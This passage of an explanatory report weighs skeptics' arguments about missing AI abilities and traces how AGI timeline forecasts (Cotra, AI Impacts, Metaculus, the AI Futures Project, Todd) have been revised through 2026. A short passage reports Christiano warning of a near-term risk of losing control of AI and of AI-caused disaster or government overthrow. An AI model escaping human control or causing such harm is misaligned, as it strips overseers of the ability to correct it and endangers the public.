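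In October 2026 LeCun told a conference in Seoul that robots still cannot do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself in all conditions. He accepts that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, which he considers more predictable than the real world, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). Both examples involve physical skills, which most forecasters' definitions of AGI leave out. His claim that software agents also need to predict the consequences of their actions is more relevant to AGI. If GPT-6 Astra can complete programming tasks that take a person a week, it either predicts consequences well enough for that work or does not need to.

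### Abstraction and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns in their training examples without learning the abstract rule behind them. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to repeat back any number it received in binary. All the training numbers were even, so they all ended in 0. A person would see the rule at once, but when Marcus gave the network an odd number, it changed the last digit to 0. He thinks many of the errors LLMs make have the same cause. He proposes combining neural networks with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

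Recent AI results in mathematics have weakened Marcus's argument about abstraction. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many written in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. It is hard to see how a system could produce such work without handling abstract rules. Marcus could reply that Lean is itself symbolic AI, and that language models became much better at arithmetic once developers let them write and run programs. That is a fair point, but it also means that developers can supply some of what he says is missing with tools they already have.

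He is on firmer ground about reliability. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about four hours at 80%. On the type of curve that METR fits, these two points give a simple formula:

odds of success = 16 ÷ task length in hours

The model's odds of completing a four-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs odds of 99 to 1, which limits it to tasks of about 10 minutes. At 99.9%, the limit is about one minute. These figures extend the curve well beyond what METR's data can support, but they show why a model that completes two-day programming tasks half the time may still need supervision on small jobs.

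If horizons at every success rate doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would grow from 10 minutes to eight hours in a little under two years. Unreliability would then delay AGI, but fixing it would not require a new idea. If Marcus is right, the 99% horizon should fall further behind the 50% horizon over time.

### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, thinks most AI tests measure the wrong thing, because a developer with enough training data can make a system good at almost any single task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. On this definition, someone who understands a new kind of puzzle after three examples is more intelligent than a program that needs three million. Chollet believes that language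 models mostly reuse stored patterns, and that AI also needs a way to build new programs for problems that fit none of those patterns.

He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games, and an AI system loses points if it uses more moves than people need.

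| Version | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The big jump on the first version came in December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more compute. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle.

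GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session.

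The Foundation rightly uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, but the 99.9% score is a better guide to what the complete system can do. Both tests used the same model, and better bookkeeping outside the model raised the score. With the Standard harness, Astra therefore probably lost most of its points by losing track of long games and few by failing to work out the rules, though the lower score could have looked like a lack of intelligence.

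The high scores still don't refute Chollet, because his definition takes into account how much experience a system needed to achieve them. Developers know the format of the tests and can train models on thousands of similar puzzles or games, which could raise the score without making the model a more efficient learner. The Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to devise. It took five years for any model to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI, but only about six months on the third.

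LeCun and three co-authors also prefer to measure how fast a system learns, but they reject AGI as a goal. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers easily beat him. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best at every possible problem, and conclude that specialized systems will beat general ones.

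The theorem covers all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. AGI, as forecasters define it, only has to do the work that people do. A company could meet that definition with a collection of specialized models behind one interface. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore give a reason to choose a different goal, but little reason to expect AGI to take longer.

### Learning on the job

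A new employee makes far fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from its work unless someone trains it again. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was one reason AI agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern. He said you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but would take about a decade.

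Richard Sutton went further in an interview with Patel a month earlier, calling language models a dead end. He argued that they learn to imitate what people say and don't find out from the world whether it was right. Animals act, see what happens and adjust their behavior throughout their lives, and Sutton wants AI to learn that way from the start. He thinks language models depend too much on human knowledge, although many people cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for scaling them up.

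Reinforcement learning already gives language models some of what he wants, but only during training and on problems the developer has prepared. If developers let a model keep learning afterward, they run into catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters support many skills, so an adjustment that teaches the model one company's accounting system can make its French worse.

The usual workaround is for the model to write notes and reread them later. Suppose an agent can keep a million tokens in view and reads or writes 100,000 an hour. After ten hours it has no room left and must condense what it has learned. Notes are fine for recording a client's address or a list of past mistakes, but they are less useful for skills people learn through practice, such as knowing when a client is about to lose patience.

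Developers can also use recent experience to train the next model. With new models every few months, this is a slow form of continual learning. But one model serves all customers, so it can't learn each company's habits separately, and many companies would refuse to share the necessary data.

By late 2026, no one had publicly shown a model that kept improving at one job for months, as a good employee does, or one that learned new skills as efficiently as people do across a wide range of work. AI systems also couldn't handle ordinary objects in an unfamiliar house as well as a child can, and Anthropic still relied on human scientists for research taste. These gaps matter more for AGI than the points models have yet to gain on ARC-AGI-3.

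### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Respondents also chose to take part rather than being randomly sampled, so the percentage may not hold for AI researchers in general.

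The question covered only scaling, not when AGI would arrive, how many new ideas it would need, or how hard they would be to find. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 from a language model with a better memory could answer "very unlikely", as could someone who expected it in 2130. "Current approaches" was also ambiguous. The first reasoning models had come out only six months earlier, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger versions of earlier models.

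In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Brodsky writes that most of the researchers surveyed thought deep learning alone would not be enough. The 76% doesn't support so strong a claim, because a researcher who doubts current approaches might still expect a new deep learning method to work. Francesca Rossi, a past president of AAAI, told Brodsky that some models could solve gold-medal problems from the Mathematical Olympiad but still failed at simple arithmetic. Like Marcus, she favors adding a symbolic program, which could check whether a language model's answer makes sense. The survey is good evidence that many researchers in early 2025 expected AGI to need something new, but it provides no evidence about how long that would take to find.

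### Multiplying the odds

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that AGI requires so many developments that at least one will probably not happen in time. Their argument does not depend on any single missing ability. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each development by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

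| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
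| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.06%, and the chance of avoiding every derailment is 37.7%:

0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.004, or 0.4%

The method is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier successes, but people find such estimates very hard to make. If someone had already invented AI that could do almost any job for less than $25 an hour, investors would be desperate to buy chips for it, so a 46% chance of massive chip production looks low.

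If the ten numbers instead describe each step on its own, the combined probability depends on how closely the steps are correlated. With no correlation, it is still 0.4%. With the strongest possible correlation, every future that achieves the hardest step also achieves all the others, and the combined probability is 16%, the smallest number in the table. The same ten estimates can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 40.

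The 16% for running costs also now looks too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought cost efficiency would have to improve at least 100,000-fold. Genewein and colleagues consider a fourfold yearly fall in compute costs conservative, and at that rate a 100,000-fold improvement takes 8.3 years. They also cite two studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year. AGI could still be expensive to run in 2043 despite these trends, because it may need far more computation than today's models.

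| Change to the estimates | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Raise the running-cost step to 80% | 2.0% |
| Leave out robots | 0.7% |
| Both | 3.3% |
| Leave out robots and raise the other four technical steps to 80% | 15% |

The 80% figures are illustrative. Leaving out robots is reasonable for anyone who defines AGI by cognitive work.

The list also includes five events that could slow progress and none that could speed it up. An arms race between countries could bring in far more money, or early AI systems that do research, though expensive, could find a much cheaper design. If such a surprise had a 5% chance of leading to transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability would be at least 5%, whatever the product of the other numbers.

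The paper usefully points out that cheap AI workers for every job require much more than a clever algorithm, but it offers little support for the idea that a missing insight will hold up AGI. Only the first two of its ten steps are mainly about new ideas. It gives those two a combined 24% chance, and the other eight reduce that to 0.4%.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies must build products with it, people learn to use them, and organizations change how they work. Early in the 20th century, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. In medicine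 and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further.

Suppose that in 2028 a company finishes an AI that diagnoses patients better than a hospital's doctors do. The hospital may need clinical trials, new record systems and an agreement about who is liable for errors, so it might not rely on the AI until 2038. Under the definitions forecasters use, the relevant date for AGI would be 2028, even though the effects on patients and doctors would come ten years later.

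Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about AGI's effects, not its arrival. Genewein and colleagues also think AGI itself may turn out to be a normal technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. But part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about capability. Some skills can be learned only through real use, and developers have to collect that experience slowly where errors can kill people. Companies spent years testing self-driving cars on public roads for this reason.

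Slow adoption could also delay AGI by limiting the revenue that pays for compute. But AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, so the automation of AI research could be far ahead of adoption elsewhere.

### Extensions or a new idea

Optimists agree with the skeptics about many of the gaps but expect developers to fill them by extending present methods. The history of algorithms gives them some support. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small improvements, though Gundlach and colleagues give the transformer a much larger share. But Genewein and colleagues also think it equally possible that progress under the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

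Reasoning models are the best precedent for the optimists. Before late 2024, language models did so badly on ARC-AGI that many people thought the test would require a different kind of AI. OpenAI then got a much higher score with o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the transformer and text prediction and added more reinforcement learning. People can disagree about whether this was a new idea or an extension of old ones, but for a forecast it matters more that developers found it within a few years, while they were still scaling up the older methods.

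World models might be added in a similar way. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports that a world model can improve a robot controller built on a model of images and language. If such combinations work well, LeCun could be wrong that language models are a dead end, even if he is right that world models are the missing piece.

Better experiments could distinguish the two views. To test continual learning, a company could give an agent one job for six months, leave its parameters fixed, let it keep notes, and compare its monthly error rate with that of a newly hired person. If the agent kept improving for as long as the person did, notes would be enough for that job. If it stopped improving after two weeks, and each new model started out better but stopped improving just as soon, Karpathy and Sutton's objection would look much stronger.

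A test of Chollet's claim would need skills that no developer could have prepared for, such as playing games invented after training ended. Researchers would count how many examples people and models each needed to reach the same level. If the optimists are right, each generation of models will need fewer examples, even without special training.

Testing LeCun's claim requires comparing his method with a controller built on a language model, using the same robot data and the same compute. Both systems would have to cook or clean in houses they had never seen. If his system's lead grew each time researchers increased the compute, scaling up language models would look like the wrong way to get those skills. If the lead shrank, developers could do without the missing idea.

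## How forecasts of AGI's arrival have been revised

Forecasters must choose a date before the results of such tests are known. They have been predicting human-level AI for more than sixty years, and the dates that have passed were too early.

### Three early forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles by breaking a goal into smaller ones. Simon believed that people solve problems in roughly this way, so he expected the same methods to work on harder problems as computers got faster. James Lighthill challenged this assumption in 1973 by pointing out how quickly the number of possibilities grows as problems get larger.

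In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine as intelligent as the average person was three to eight years away, and that it would then teach itself and reach genius level within months. Minsky later disputed the quotation. Programs at MIT could already solve calculus problems, and another program there could follow English instructions about toy blocks on a simulated table. The forecast depended on the assumption that machines able to do what people find difficult would soon acquire common sense. But the blocks program could discuss only blocks, and its methods did not work for larger subjects.

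Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. In 1988 he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike competence before 2010. He estimated that a computer needs about a billion calculations a second to match the retina, and that the brain does about 10,000 times as much work:

1 billion × 10,000 = 10 trillion calculations per second

Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody had a program that could make one think like a person. Moravec assumed that the software would arrive at about the same time as the hardware. He also compared the brain with a finished program and left out the computation needed to train it. At that speed, GPT-4's training run would have taken about 63,000 years.

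### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" in a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with an estimate that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second, then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the training compute for a comparable system.

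The lowest anchor was the computation in a person's brain from birth to about age 30, or roughly a billion seconds:

1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP

The highest estimate, about 1e41 FLOP, was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave these two estimates only 15% of the weight combined. She gave 65% to a set of estimates in between, based on how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. These depend on how long the network has to work before it gets feedback. If feedback comes every second, training takes fairly little computation, but if the network must finish a week-long project first, each round of feedback takes far more.

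Finally, she projected when somebody could afford each amount, which gave a median near 2050. For the years after 2025 she assumed that compute would halve in price about every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the largest training budget would double every two years. Together these rates give:

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5x a year

Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for the same three factors imply that effective compute grows 11.25x a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes less than six years, compared with about 15 years at Cotra's rates.

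In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now set a lower threshold, because she thought AI able to automate research would be enough to transform the world soon afterward. She also thought it more likely that developers could train such a system on short tasks with quick feedback. Progress had surprised her several times. She also now took into account that early AI systems would attract more money and help with research.

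Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much an engineered system needs, since that depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the median depends heavily on how a forecaster weights them. GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor and was not AGI. Still, Cotra's method let critics see which assumption produced the date, and she could change one assumption without starting over.

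### Surveys and crowds

Experts in an early poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The research group AI Impacts has since surveyed AI researchers four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest of these surveys, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

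| Forecasters | Asked in | What must exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Same | 2059 or 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | One system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
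| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | A longer list, including building a model car by robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Agreement among panelists that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews survey | October 2026 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

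Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys changed most between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts points out that the two surveys were only fourteen months apart and asked mostly identical questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, also gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, which the median date doesn't show.

To calculate the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The date therefore doesn't represent a typical researcher's answer. Suppose three researchers give a 90%, a 45% and a 15% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The average is 50%, so the survey's date would be 2040, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. AI Impacts'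 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of the middle half of the answers instead of a random selection of individual curves.

A more basic problem with the 2024 survey is that it probably reached too few of the people building the newest systems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses taken from papers at leading academic venues, where the top AI companies now publish less, and analyzed 1,580 responses. The answers were also more than a year and a half old by September 2026.

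Forecasts still depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task. That gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022. Nobody knows why answers to such similar questions differ so much.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of AGI's arrival on Metaculus shortened from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. That would mean around 2030, slightly earlier than the harder question's date of October 2032. The robot test may explain the later date.

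The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. An expert who held both median views, 80% and a date of 2050, would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until some years later. After a company builds AGI, most panelists might also take a while to agree that it exists.

In the Cybernews survey, 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The sample is small, and Cybernews used a less demanding definition than AI Impacts. 52% also thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% held both views and so did not expect the need for a breakthrough to cause a long delay.

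### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months and explains why, so its reasons are easier to follow than those of a crowd. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

In the group's forecast, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took it for the median. If a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Kokotajlo later explained that the authors' own forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

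In December 2025 the group moved its dates later. Its new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his forecast was now around 2030. The article also gives 2034 as the model's date for superintelligence, which comes after AGI in the model.

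A check of the scenario against real events seemed to support the delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's year of rapid acceleration ran from January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 49 months after, which is late 2027 to about mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to add to the delay, though automated research could offset it. By July, newer data had raised the estimate from 65% to about 75%.

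| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

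The April revision followed METR's new measurements and the release of several strong models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of AI time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had reached an annualized $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

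By August the group wanted a method that depended less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. With no help from AI the uplift is 1, so they extrapolate the part above 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the uplift of an automated coder at 20x, and the doubling time at five months. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

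log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The result is sensitive to inputs that are hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after an adjustment, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.2x, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, the date would be May 2029.

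Methods based on uplift, time horizons and revenue gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident, but it was still very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The August model also accounted for developers having to train a new model before they can use many software improvements, which made extremely fast acceleration less likely.

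### The November 2026 revision

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within a week. On November 10, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, defining AGI as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. They thought AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

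They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
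| Run the full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about how hard research is and how much AI helps. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues discarded the futures without one, which left only those in which AI already helps a great deal, and most of these reach the next milestone quickly. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in the typical future they had kept.

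This assumes that METR's estimate is correct, but a surprising measurement can be wrong. Suppose the prior chance of such a speed-up was 4%, and METR was eight times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was real. The probability should then rise only to 25%. The factor of eight is invented, and Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, including reasons to think that their August model was mistaken. But the example shows why it matters that Anthropic redacted so much of the report.

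The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by only 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. If AI caused 44% of a doubling, as Tadepalli's argument implies, the factor would be about 1.4. Several methods in the table also depend on Anthropic's figures or its employees' estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

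### Others who moved, and their critics

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI would cause a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This forecast is about danger, and "reasonable chance" could mean well under 50%, so it can't be compared directly with median dates for AGI's arrival.

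Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy and Sutton, had long been one of the better-known doubters of very short forecasts. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any office work. According to thezvi, he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than learning on the job, so his forecast has moved earlier by more than two years.

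thezvi thinks that people were right to shorten their forecasts but that some have gone too far. He gives the superhuman AI researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why METR's report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months. His point weakens the case for a sudden revision in November, but strengthens the case for an earlier one.

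Others think the evidence is too thin. One skeptic told readers that METR's report "is missing too much", Mother Jones reported. Cotra, who is among those most alarmed by the report, also wants far more concrete evidence. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models. It found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, although many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

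OpenAI's result could mean that Anthropic has learned to use AI in research better than OpenAI has, or that Anthropic was catching up, as Naam argues. Either way, industry-wide forecasts should not treat Anthropic's doubling as typical. Naam also thinks forecasters should now rely on companies' records of real work, which show slower progress than *AI 2027* implied.

The November revisions also aren't independent, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson all shortened their forecasts mainly in response to one report on one company. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond that report. If METR published a correction, many of these dates would probably move later together.

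### Scoring the forecasters

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

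| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
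| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Largest AI company's run rate in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts respondents: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though not yet formally validated |

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. If a score had risen from 2% to 4% in one year, he would have expected the same amount of progress to raise a score of 10% to 12%, but it may raise that score to 20%.

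AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four it marks as wrong came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

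Amodei's miss fits Todd's rule fairly well. He predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. The prediction failed if judged strictly by its deadline, but a planner who expected the change in 2035 would have been further off. Both lists are short, though, and someone chose what to include in each. The Ledger lists the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

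Todd's rule is much less reliable for AGI. In January 2025 Amodei thought AGI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, at most three years ahead. If it takes one to three times as long as forecast, it would arrive by around the end of 2033 at the latest. But Todd derived the rule from events less than two years ahead, most of them measurable. Musk's missed forecast is the closest on either list to a forecast of AGI.

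Nobody can yet say who is best at predicting the arrival of AGI itself. A forecast of 2025 is known to be too early once that year ends without AGI, but a forecast of 2050 can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Until then, the only forecasts known to be wrong will be those that were too early, even if most forecasts are actually too late. People may also disagree about when AGI has arrived and forecasts can be judged, since 22% of the researchers in one survey think it already exists.

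Someone who saw in 2024 that reasoning models would improve quickly probably understands something about the field that will also help in forecasting AGI. But economic effects have not kept up with test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, and finds it more puzzling as a result that daily life has changed so little. If models can solve famous math problems before they noticeably affect employment, a high test score may be a weaker sign that AGI is near than forecasters once assumed.

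### What moved the dates

Most of the large revisions came from changed views about software, especially how much AI will contribute to its own development.

| Revision | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 10 years earlier | Software progress, expected automation and a lower bar |
| AI Impacts, 2022 to 2023 | About 13 years earlier | Probably the abilities of new language models |
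| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | About 3 years later | Less expected help from AI in research |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower threshold |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 5 to 8 months earlier | Faster measured progress and new methods, one based on revenue |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 1 to 3 years earlier | METR's evidence that AI speeds up research |

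In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later because it decided it had expected too much help from AI before full automation. In November 2026, it decided it had expected too little and moved the dates earlier. New evidence about how much AI helps before full automation could easily move them by years again.

Changes in definitions also affected forecasts. Roughly a third of Kokotajlo's April revision came from lowering his threshold for an automated coder, which reflects a change in what he thought the milestone required rather than faster progress toward it.

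None of the six revisions came from a shortage of chips, power or money. Those inputs had mostly grown at least as fast as forecasters assumed, and much faster than Cotra assumed. They matter more to forecasts that put AGI in the 2030s. If OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn 2026 turns out to be the start of a wider slump, a forecaster with a median of 2028 might add a few months, while one with a median of 2035 might add several years.

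### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

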